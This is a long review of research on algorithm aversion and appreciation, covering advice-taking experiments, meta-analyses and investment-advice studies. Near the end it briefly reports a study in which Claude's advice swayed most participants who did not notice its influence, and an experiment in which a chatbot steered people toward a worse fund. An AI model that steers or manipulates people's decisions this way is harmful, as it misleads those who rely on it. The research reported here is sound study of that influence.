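*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three, laboratory participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read about real past applicants, including their test scores, work experience and interview ratings, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. In the other two, online participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

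A statistical model did the same prediction task with the same information. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's predictions, a human's predictions, both, or neither, with the true results shown alongside any predictions. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's predictions would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment was someone else who had done the task earlier.

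Participants would have earned more with the model in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. These participants were also less likely to choose it, although the drop was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

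The effect varied widely in size. The published test results imply a correlation of −0.38 between seeing both forecasters, rather than not seeing the model, and choosing the model in the first admissions experiment. The correlation was −0.23 when the human forecaster was another participant, and −0.12 and −0.15 in the two airline experiments. The effect was therefore weakest where the model's advantage was largest, as one would expect if people respond at least partly to how much better an algorithm is. However, the airline experiments also used a different kind of participant and let people bet on only one prediction.

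Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. In their first experiment, participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's predictions. Participants' average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

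Another measure from the larger airline experiment complicates this explanation. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who saw the model's predictions lowered their estimate for it to 15, and those who saw their own lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, so by this measure people did not judge the model's errors more harshly than their own. The estimate for the model fell by more states because people had expected more of it to begin with.

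The choices also depended on more than expected accuracy. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Among participants in the larger airline experiment who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform. A smaller majority, 55%, chose it after seeing it perform and make errors.

Participants thought that humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, an algorithm's errors predict its future performance better than a person's errors predict theirs, and it makes some sense to react more strongly to them. The stronger reaction was not justified in these experiments, because participants got no feedback while making the predictions that counted and so had no chance to improve.

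### Taking an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) mostly reports advice-taking experiments. In each experiment in the table below, everyone got the same advice and only its label differed. The last two columns give the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

| Task | Participants | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people |
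|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in a chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing someone's weight, mostly young adults at a university | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave the algorithm more weight every time, even in the dating task, where one might expect them to trust human intuition. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

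In the last experiment, a further 52 people chose between the algorithm and another participant before seeing any advice, and 75% chose the algorithm.

The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how either forecaster had performed. When the alternative was another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. The gap therefore seems to reflect people's confidence in themselves rather than a poor opinion of algorithms.

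Overconfidence may also have added to the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. In one of their admissions experiments, some participants had an easy target, earning a bonus for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were more confident in themselves than those with stricter targets and less likely to choose the model, although their opinion of the model was no lower.

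Experts were the other exception. Logg and colleagues gave the weight-guessing task and three forecasts to 70 national security professionals and 301 online participants. The forecasts concerned electric car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and the timing of Brexit. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were resisting advice in general rather than algorithms in particular.

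With the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. But this comparison covers only three events, and for one of them the algorithm estimated a 12% chance of an outcome that occurred, so it is weak evidence that experts generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a follow-up experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weights were 1 and 0.5, so participants gave each source less than half the weight they should have, and the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

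### Where the two papers agree

In both papers, some participants chose between an algorithm and a human before seeing how either performed. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants in this situation also preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. They add that other researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it never claimed to show.

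A loan officer could behave as both papers describe, at first giving a scoring system's advice more weight than a colleague's, then abandoning the system after it approves a borrower who defaults.

Results on the airline task still disagree. According to Logg and colleagues, Dietvorst's participants were roughly indifferent before seeing any predictions, but two-thirds of Logg's participants chose the algorithm over themselves. The materials were almost the same, and both groups took part online. Attitudes may have changed between the experiments, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

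Both papers also compared algorithms only with the participants themselves or with other ordinary participants and forecasters, not with doctors or other professionals whom people would normally consult. Someone who prefers an algorithm to a stranger's guess about a photograph may still prefer a dermatologist's judgement when one is available.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argued that whether people prefer human or machine judgement depends on the task. They found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective (calling for intuition or feeling) than for tasks that seemed objective. Their evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000.

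In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain this by people's belief that machines share their capacity for logic but not for emotion. People therefore expect algorithms to do badly at tasks they themselves approach emotionally.

How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a test in which people were more likely to click on an ad for dating advice from an algorithm when the ad presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner. But a click shows curiosity, and many people who click would never let an algorithm choose their partner.

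Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more humanlike in understanding emotion. They advise companies to publish evidence that an algorithm outperforms people, and to explain that algorithms can detect and understand emotions. Such evidence helps customers judge the product, but claims about emotion could mislead them unless the particular algorithm does understand emotions and this helps with the task.

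The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account, since people gave more weight to the algorithm on a question about attraction. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports Castelo and colleagues' explanation that Logg's participants were deciding for other people, while studies that find aversion ask people to decide for themselves. This explanation fits the dating task but not the weight-guessing task, where nobody was deciding for another person. It also doesn't fit the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, where participants avoided the model when predicting how strangers would fare and how states ranked.

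A simpler explanation is that a prediction of how someone will rate a date can be right or wrong, even if the rating is a matter of taste. A person could trust an algorithm to predict Julia's preferences without wanting to rely on one to decide their own.

### Adjustable algorithms and other remedies

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In their three studies, people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts.

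Their adjustments may make the forecasts worse, but limiting the adjustments limits how much worse. In the first admissions experiment from 2015, people's predictions missed by 26.6 percentiles on average and the model's by 22.1, so choosing their own predictions over the model's added 4.5 percentiles of error. If people could adjust each of the model's predictions by at most two percentiles, they would add no more than two percentiles to its average error, even if every adjustment was in the wrong direction. A manager who can't persuade staff to use a model unchanged may therefore get more accurate forecasts by letting them make small adjustments than by letting them ignore it.

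Letting people adjust an algorithm's output works for scores and quantities. It is harder to apply to a decision with two outcomes, such as whether to approve a loan, because there is no room for a small adjustment. It also doesn't help the applicant, who has no control over the adjustment.

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23).

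They compared interventions aimed at the person, the algorithm and the context in which the two interact. Changing the context had the largest effect, a medium-sized 0.55. They recommend further tests of measures such as telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms.

These measures would probably increase reliance on a bad algorithm too. Telling doctors how popular a diagnostic aid is, for example, doesn't help them spot its mistakes. Letting them adjust its output has an advantage, because a doctor who notices a mistake can correct it, within any limits the hospital sets.

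### Capability and personal treatment

In the meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting findings using 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI if they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't need personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human.

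MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports a study in which coders rated 93 decision contexts for how capable AI seems and how much the task seems to need personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI where it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* lists sales forecasting and dating a painting to an art period among the tasks where people prefer AI. People resist using AI to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it may be as good as a human, because they consider these tasks personal.

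The same task can seem personal to one party and not to the other. MIT Sloan describes a recruiter who sees sorting CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants consider their own applications extremely personal.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis with the contexts divided at the median ratings for capability and personal treatment. The table gives the average d in each group, with the 80% prediction interval in brackets.

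| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.66) | −0.36 (−0.88 to 0.15) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 (−1.87 to 0.46) | −0.40 (−1.15 to 0.35) |

The averages fit the theory, since only the top-left group is positive. Capability also makes a large difference for impersonal tasks (0.20 against −0.70) but almost none for personal ones (−0.36 against −0.40), a pattern the theory doesn't emphasise. If this holds generally, making an AI better at a personal task will do little to make people prefer it.

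But every prediction interval in the table includes zero, and I² is about 92% or more in all four groups. The theory therefore explains averages much better than it predicts the result of the next study. If the true effects in each group follow a bell curve, the theory correctly predicts the direction of about 76% of the results. Always guessing that people prefer the human would be right about 63% of the time.

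The average for the top-left group hardly changes (0.23) when Qin and colleagues keep only the studies of at least median quality. But there are some signs of publication bias. Where AI seems less capable and the task more personal, published studies found a considerably stronger preference for humans than unpublished ones did.

The researchers also tested two alternative ways of describing the tasks. Thirteen coders rated how much each context involves logical reasoning and how much it involves emotion. No combination that included either rating significantly predicted when people prefer AI. Emotion made hardly any difference to the averages. Where AI seemed more capable, the average was 0.07 in less emotional contexts and 0.18 in more emotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50.

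This counts against the popular idea that people accept machines for analytical work and reject them for emotional work. It also seems to conflict with the findings of Castelo and colleagues, though a task such as choosing a font can be subjective without being emotional.

One weakness is that the ratings came from coders rather than the studies' participants. The oldest articles date from 2000, and a recent coder may think AI far more capable at a task than participants did then. The theory's claim that people prefer whichever option they think is better is also close to a truism. Its claim about personal treatment is more informative, and matches Longoni and colleagues' finding that patients fear a machine will overlook what is different about them.

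**Other influences**

Qin and colleagues also found that the preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, and stronger when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour. It was also stronger when separate groups judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. Experiments that ask separate groups for their opinions are therefore the most likely to find a preference for AI.

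The preference for AI was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, which Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes to people worrying less about losing their jobs to AI. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show that unemployment or education is the cause.

### Context, time and method

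*Not all AI is created equal*, the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, is almost the same size, with 440 results from 76,142 people. Zehnle's team argues that resistance to AI depends on the context, is declining, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The table gives some averages from their *Descriptive Statistics*. Negative numbers mean people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

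| What the researchers compared | Average d |
|---|---|
| Human alternative: expert; non-expert | −0.27; 0.01 |
| AI's autonomy: extensive; limited | −0.28; −0.05 |
| AI's performance: worse than the human's; equal; better | −0.53; −0.23; −0.11 |
| Name for the AI: robot; algorithm; assistant; system | −0.83; −0.24; −0.22; −0.17 |
| Response: feelings; behaviour; beliefs | −0.31; −0.22; −0.11 |
| Use: transport; law and public safety; social welfare | −0.80; −0.45; −0.40 |
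| Use: finance; healthcare; entertainment; management | −0.26; −0.19; −0.18; −0.12 |
| Task: subjective; objective | −0.26; −0.19 |

The top row helps explain the results of Logg and colleagues. People are averse to algorithms only when the alternative is an expert, and most of Logg's participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people. The autonomy row fits the studies on adjustable algorithms, because people hardly mind an AI that leaves them in charge.

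The performance row is relevant to algorithm aversion in the strict sense. When the AI outperformed the human, the average of −0.11 was not significantly different from zero. This average comes from only 35 results, but it gives little support to the idea that people generally reject algorithms they know to be superior.

The difference between subjective and objective tasks was not statistically significant either. It is in the direction Castelo and colleagues would expect, but only 69 of the results concern subjective tasks.

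Aversion also seems to have declined. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. In the later period, people's beliefs about AI, such as how competent it is, were neutral (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. Part of the decline may have occurred because researchers moved on to more appealing uses of AI, and comparing different studies from different years can't separate this from a change in people's attitudes.

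The claim about method has the least support, because no single realistic study feature, such as payment or a field setting, significantly reduced aversion. Aversion was stronger when the same people judged both the AI and the human. Qin and colleagues also found this, which makes it one of the firmer results in either analysis.

### What the two meta-analyses include

Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots with a body, but Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked by far the strongest aversion. The latter estimate, −0.83, comes from only 13 results, so a few unpopular robots could have produced it. The teams also collected different research. Zehnle and colleagues looked for responses from consumers, and more than a third of their results concern operations and management. Qin and colleagues included any comparison between AI and a human, including studies of news articles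 written by software, target detection and driverless cars.

In other respects, the analyses agree more than their main results suggest. Weighting the four groups in Qin's supplement by their number of results gives a rough overall average of −0.28, close to Zehnle's −0.21. Both averages suggest a mild preference for humans, but individual results vary enormously. Qin's collection includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo and their colleagues, so it is not an independent test of those researchers' ideas.

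Almost none of this research is about chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The newest articles in Qin's list date from 2022, so effectively all the studies came earlier. In Zehnle's collection, 140 of the 440 results (32%) date from before 2020 and the newest from 2023. Experiments usually take months or years to publish, so most of the rest probably also predate widespread use of ChatGPT.

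Esade's article on *Not all AI is created equal* says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when such tools appeared. The published averages can't show this because they combine everything from 2020 on into one period. In *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) invite other researchers to submit new results, which could eventually help test the claim.

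### A chatbot that gives medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain or a new prescription is a useful test, because each explanation makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues: visible errors | Patients use the chatbot until they see it make a mistake |
| Logg and colleagues: source of advice | They give it more weight than another layperson, but less readily prefer it to their own opinion |
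| Castelo and colleagues: objectivity | They trust it more on drug interactions than on whether an operation is worth the pain |
| Qin and colleagues: capability and personal treatment | They prefer a doctor for anything that seems personal, however capable the chatbot is |
| Zehnle and colleagues: context | They slightly prefer a doctor, less so if the chatbot only advises |

The explanation based on visible errors is hard to apply to medical chatbots. Many medical errors will go unnoticed, because a patient whose rash clears up rarely learns whether the chatbot's advice was right. Regular users have also already seen chatbots make mistakes on other subjects, so few of them resemble the participants who had never seen the model perform. Participants in those experiments also didn't have to decide whether a mistake about history should count against advice about a rash.

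In the higher-quality studies that Qin and colleagues examined, people on average preferred the human when the AI was capable and the task was personal. The average d was −0.39, with an 80% prediction interval from −0.52 to −0.26, so almost every comparable study should find the same preference. This is the most consistent result in the supplement, though it comes from only 12 samples of participants.

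A chatbot may not be comparable, however, because it can ask about a patient's history. The theory covers whether a task needs personal treatment but not whether the AI provides it. Zehnle and colleagues did compare AI that recognises what is unique about a person (−0.13) with AI that doesn't (−0.24), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zehnle and colleagues' figures give a vaguer forecast. Their average for healthcare is −0.19, and their overall prediction interval is wide enough to include almost any result. Their most useful finding for this case is that preference depends on which human the machine is compared with. The same patient could prefer a doctor to the chatbot but have no preference between the chatbot and a friend.

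In practice, choosing a human over an algorithm often means waiting, for example three weeks for a doctor, but neither meta-analysis includes waiting times or prices as moderators. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) suggests that such factors matter a great deal. It found that people often preferred to have an algorithm decide, and that their choices were more sensitive to the relative costs and benefits of the two decision-makers than to their relative accuracy. People also tended to stay with the default option.

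The theory from Qin and colleagues is the best available guide to whether patients would choose a doctor or a chatbot if both were equally easy to consult. But it does not reliably predict how many will use the chatbot, because a patient who would much rather see a doctor may still ask a free chatbot at midnight, and may then keep using it out of habit.

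## How far differing definitions explain the conflicting results

A patient who would rather see a doctor but asks a chatbot at midnight looks averse to AI in a survey and keen on it in the chatbot's usage log. If many studies differ in this way, many of their contradictions are only apparent. The view that differing definitions explain the conflicting results depends on three claims:

1. Researchers define and measure trust in different ways.
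2. Different measures can give different answers about the same people and the same system.
3. The gaps between measures are large enough, and run in the right direction, to produce the conflicts between studies.

Good evidence supports the first two. The last is partly true of investment advice, where several teams have studied similar decisions with different measures. But it is not true of the best-known conflict in the field, between algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation.

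### Missing definitions and varied measures

*A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examines 23 studies published between 2011 and 2021. Only seven define trust. Eight discuss the concept without defining it, and eight do neither.

Six of the seven studies that define trust use one of two definitions. Four use the definition by Mayer and colleagues, and two use Lee and See's. The seventh has its own. The other 16 studies don't define trust, which is a bigger problem in this collection than competing definitions. Readers have to work out what "trust" means in those studies from the questions the researchers asked.

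The collection is small, and 16 of the 23 studies used surveys, so it provides little evidence about studies of behaviour. But the meanings of words vary even within it. Bach and colleagues list "integrity" among the features that raise trust, but explain it as repeatedly completing tasks satisfactorily, which Mayer and colleagues would call ability.

When Benk and colleagues assembled their 1,156 articles on trust, they included studies of attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour, as long as the researchers called what they measured "trust", and left out studies of "reliance". An experiment on how often doctors follow a diagnostic aid would therefore qualify if the researchers called the result trust, but not if they called it reliance.

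Some researchers describe the field as fragmented, which makes findings hard to compare. They also cite an analysis of 72 definitions of trust between people, so the problem is older than AI.

Benk and colleagues also summarise a review by Vereschak and colleagues of 83 papers from 2005 to 2020 on decisions people make with AI's help. Vereschak and colleagues found that researchers take their definitions of trust from the social sciences but do not properly build them into their experiments. For example, researchers might define trust as willingness to be vulnerable, then give participants nothing to lose. Two studies can therefore share a definition and still measure different things, so comparing measures is more useful than comparing definitions.

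### Different answers from the same people

In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) reports two experiments in which 716 people played an investment game with a financial incentive. Participants first said which kind of adviser they preferred. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again.

Musso and Kappes's poster, also called *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports that participants in the first experiment averaged 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), a slight preference for humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

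Researchers would have reported mild aversion to AI if they had asked only about preferences, and none if they had recorded only investments. But the two measures are related, because people with a strong preference gave more weight to advice from their preferred source. The average preference was only about seven points from indifference, so any matching difference in the weight given to advice may have been too small to detect.

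The measures also differ in more than whether they cover what people say or what they do. People answering the preference question compare an AI with a human, but they receive each piece of advice from only one of the two. Both large meta-analyses described earlier found that people favour humans more when they judge the two side by side, so asking people to rate one adviser at a time might have reduced the stated preference.

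Participants' intentions to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. This fits the sequence Lee and See describe, in which intentions come between attitudes and behaviour. It also suggests that questionnaire answers predict behaviour better when the questions are about that behaviour.

**Credibility and changes of mind**

The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes experiments by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi with 3,600 Americans, and reports that investors prefer human expertise. In the main experiment, 1,800 people with investment experience predicted how the US stock market would do over the next year. They then read a forecast of a 5% return and predicted again. The text attributed the forecast to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone.

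The table gives the forecast's average credibility rating and how far people moved toward the forecast for each percentage point of initial disagreement.

| Source of the forecast | Credibility (1 to 7) | Movement per point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4.39 | 0.52 |
| Analysts using AI | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| AI alone | 4.14 | 0.50 |

Investors rated the AI's forecast as clearly less credible than the analysts', but they shifted their views almost as far toward it, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. They shifted significantly less only when the analysts used AI, although they did not rate that forecast as clearly less credible than the analysts' own. Investors would therefore seem to distrust AI alone most if distrust is measured by credibility ratings, but analysts using AI most if it is measured by changes of mind.

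**Advisers and their advice**

Two questions in the same questionnaire can also produce conflicting results. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports that participants rated advisers on social and personal problems as less competent when they knew the adviser was an AI. But the researchers found no evidence that participants thought less of the recommendations. Someone could report this as distrust of AI advisers or as acceptance of AI advice.

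People may also misjudge how much a system affects them. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that 86% of participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic followed advice from its chatbot Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that Claude had played a role in their decision. Some of those who did not acknowledge it may have been right, because anyone who already agreed with the advice would have made the same decision without it. For the rest, a questionnaire about reliance would have missed most of Claude's influence.

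Research on moral advice supports the same conclusion. In the preprint by Everett and colleagues that illustrated the jingle fallacy, people said they trusted human advisers more, but human advice did not change their judgements more than AI advice did. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) concludes that people give way to AI advice on everyday dilemmas, though selectively.

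### An invented example

Suppose 100 people forecast share prices. Sixty say they would rather have a human adviser, 25 would rather have an AI, and 15 have no preference. Each person then makes many forecasts, some with human advice and some with AI advice, and always moves their forecast 40% of the way toward the advice.

The typical error is $10 for both the participants and the human advisers, and $20 for the AI. If the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated with each other, the earlier formula gives a best weight of 0.5 for the human advice and 0.2 for the AI's.

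| Measure | Human advice | AI advice | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer this adviser | 60 | 25 | Aversion to AI |
| Average weight of advice | 0.4 | 0.4 | No difference |
| Weight that would minimise error | 0.5 | 0.2 | Over-reliance on AI |

Three teams could each study a different measure of trust and publish findings that seem to contradict one another, even though all three are true of the same people.

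Only the last finding depends on how good the advice is. Participants move 40% of the way toward the AI's forecasts and end up with a typical error of $10, the same as if they had ignored the AI. Moving 20% of the way would be best and would reduce their error to about $9. If the AI's typical error were $5 instead of $20, it would be best to move 80% of the way, and moving 40% would count as under-reliance.

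*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats weight of advice as an index of "trust behaviour" and cites 0.3 as the average that studies typically report. Such an average can conceal very different responses. If 40 people in the invented example had adopted the AI's forecasts completely and 60 had ignored them, the average weight would still have been 0.4, but the typical error across the group would have been about $15 instead of $10.

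### Direction and size of the differences

Differences between measures could be a simple explanation for the conflicting results if they were consistent, for example if people generally spoke against AI but acted on its advice. Musso's experiments and the preprint on moral advice fit that pattern.

Two meta-analyses do not fit the idea that people favour AI more in their behaviour than in their attitudes. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes another meta-analysis, in which people considered AI advice as valid as human advice when they only had to evaluate it, but generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

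These findings may be compatible if choosing an adviser and responding to advice are treated as separate behaviours. If the behavioural studies in a meta-analysis mostly let people choose between an AI and a human, they could show more aversion than attitude studies do, while experiments on how much weight people give advice showed less. This is plausible, but testing it would require a meta-analysis that codes the two behaviours separately.

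The conflict between Dietvorst and Logg is harder to explain by differing definitions, because both teams mainly measured behaviour. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster and Logg's mostly took advice, but that difference doesn't explain the conflict either, because Logg's participants also favoured the algorithm when they had to choose. Differences in what participants had seen the algorithm do, and in whom they were comparing it with, explain more.

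Studies that use the same measure have also produced conflicting results. Logg's participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than people's advice, while Musso's gave the two about equal weight.

**A rough estimate of size**

The averages published by Zehnle and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of measure could matter. Their 95% prediction interval, from −1.20 to 0.78, implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, or a variance of about 0.25.

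The averages for feelings, behaviour and beliefs run from −0.31 to −0.11, a span of 0.20. Numbers within that span have a variance of at most (0.20/2)², or 0.01, reached only when half of them are at each end. The type of response can therefore account for at most about 4% of the variation in the true effects. The same calculation gives upper limits on how much other differences between studies can explain.

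| Difference between studies | Span of the averages | Most it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, behaviour or beliefs | 0.20 | 4% |
| Expert or non-expert human | 0.28 | 8% |
| 2015 to 2019, or 2020 on | 0.30 | 9% |
| AI performs worse, equally well or better | 0.42 | 17% |

These limits rely on the published averages, which do not adjust for other differences between the studies. The three types of response are also broad, and a finer division, such as one that separates choosing an adviser from taking advice, might explain more than 4% of the variation. But the type of response has the lowest limit in the table, and even the four limits added together come to less than 40%. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as the particular system or task.

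### Investment advice

Comparing studies of a single topic removes some of these other differences. Four projects on investment are useful here, along with the experiments by Musso and Kappes and by Verdickt and Stradi.

Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, ran five experiments with 3,828 people. In the first, participants judged it less permissible for an algorithm than for a fund manager to exclude shares in morally controversial companies from a portfolio. Participants in further experiments showed a similar aversion when the industry was not controversial, and when the algorithm could buy more of the controversial shares instead of excluding them.

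*OSC study examines role of artificial intelligence in retail investing* describes an online simulation by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator. Researchers told participants that a suggestion for investing an imaginary $20,000 came from a human provider, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. In its slides on the results, the Ontario Securities Commission (2024) reports only small, non-significant differences between the three sources in how closely people followed the suggestion.

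In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with 1,176 people and real incentives. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when people could choose their adviser in another experiment, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

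In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

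| Study | Measure | Human alternative | Name for the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niszczota and Kaszás | Rating of permissibility | Fund manager | Algorithm | Favours human |
| Verdickt and Stradi | Rating of credibility | Bank analysts | AI model | Favours human |
| Musso and Kappes | Stated preference | Human adviser | AI adviser | Slightly favours human |
| Merkle | Choice of adviser | Financial professional | ChatGPT | Favours human |
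| Verdickt and Stradi | Change in forecast | Bank analysts | AI model | No clear difference |
| Musso and Kappes | Weight of advice | Human adviser | AI adviser | No difference |
| Ontario Securities Commission | Closeness to suggestion | Financial services provider | AI tool | No clear difference |
| Merkle | Rate of following | Financial professional | ChatGPT | Favours AI |
| Greubel and colleagues | Choice of fund | Adviser with an incentive | AI chatbot | Favours AI |

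In these studies, the result depends closely on the measure. Participants favoured the human when they rated or chose an adviser, but when they responded to a particular piece of advice, they treated human and AI advice alike or followed the AI more. A smaller experiment by Verdickt and Stradi is a partial exception. People moved somewhat less toward a forecast from ChatGPT than toward the analysts' forecast, though the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level).

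The distinction between judging an adviser and responding to advice is more useful than the one between stated trust and reliance, which the simplest version of the theory uses. That version does not fit Merkle's experiment, where choosing an adviser was behaviour but matches the ratings.

The type of human the AI was compared with can't explain the pattern, because it was some kind of adviser or finance professional in nearly every study. The name for the AI can't explain it either, since some results for ChatGPT favour the AI and others favour the human. Publication date could explain part of it, because the two results that favour AI come from the two newest projects. But Merkle found opposite results within one project, and stated preference and weight of advice differed among the same participants in the same game.

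The studies also differ in whether the advice itself changed along with its source, and this difference matches the results almost as well as the choice of measure does. Verdickt and Stradi gave everyone the same forecast and changed only its stated source, which made little difference to how far people shifted their views. In the two projects where people followed AI more, the AI produced the advice. ChatGPT's recommendations may have been better or clearer than the professional's, and a chatbot that answers questions may argue more persuasively than a person does. Either could persuade people who don't particularly trust AI.

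The fund experiment gives some support to this last explanation. The chatbot influenced people just as much when the researchers said it came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. People who based their decisions on whether the adviser deserved trust should have become more cautious, like the driver who learns that her navigation app favours sponsored routes.

### Other explanations for the conflicts

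The human alternative hardly varied across the investment studies, so they provide little evidence about its effect. It seems to matter a great deal when studies on different topics are compared. Most of Logg's participants chose an algorithm over another participant, while most of Merkle's chose a financial professional over ChatGPT. Both teams measured a choice, so the measure can't explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, so they may explain some of it.

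The name and description of the AI can also change the result. In a separate experiment with 600 people, Verdickt and Stradi kept the forecast the same but varied the method the AI supposedly used. People moved further toward the forecast when told that the AI used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method. Telling them that it used deep learning had no such effect, although research has found that deep learning forecasts stock returns better. The researchers suggest that people avoid methods that sound complex, or prefer familiar ones.

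**Study design** affects results partly through what participants see before they answer. Merkle's participants were less willing to follow AI after seeing how their investments were doing partway through. Merkle thinks these outcomes distracted them from the quality of the advice, since a sensible investment can lose money by chance. Dietvorst's participants also became less willing to use an algorithm once they saw its results. Two otherwise identical experiments may therefore produce different findings if only one shows participants the outcomes.

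Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had people choose between pieces of advice instead of advisers. They compared answers from the language model GPT-4 with those of the ethics columnist at the *New York Times*. The 187 participants rated the two about equally useful, but 57% preferred the AI's advice in a direct choice, whereas participants in Merkle's experiment favoured the expert. The experiments covered different subjects, but they also differed in when people made their choice. People who have already read the advice do not have to guess how good it will be.

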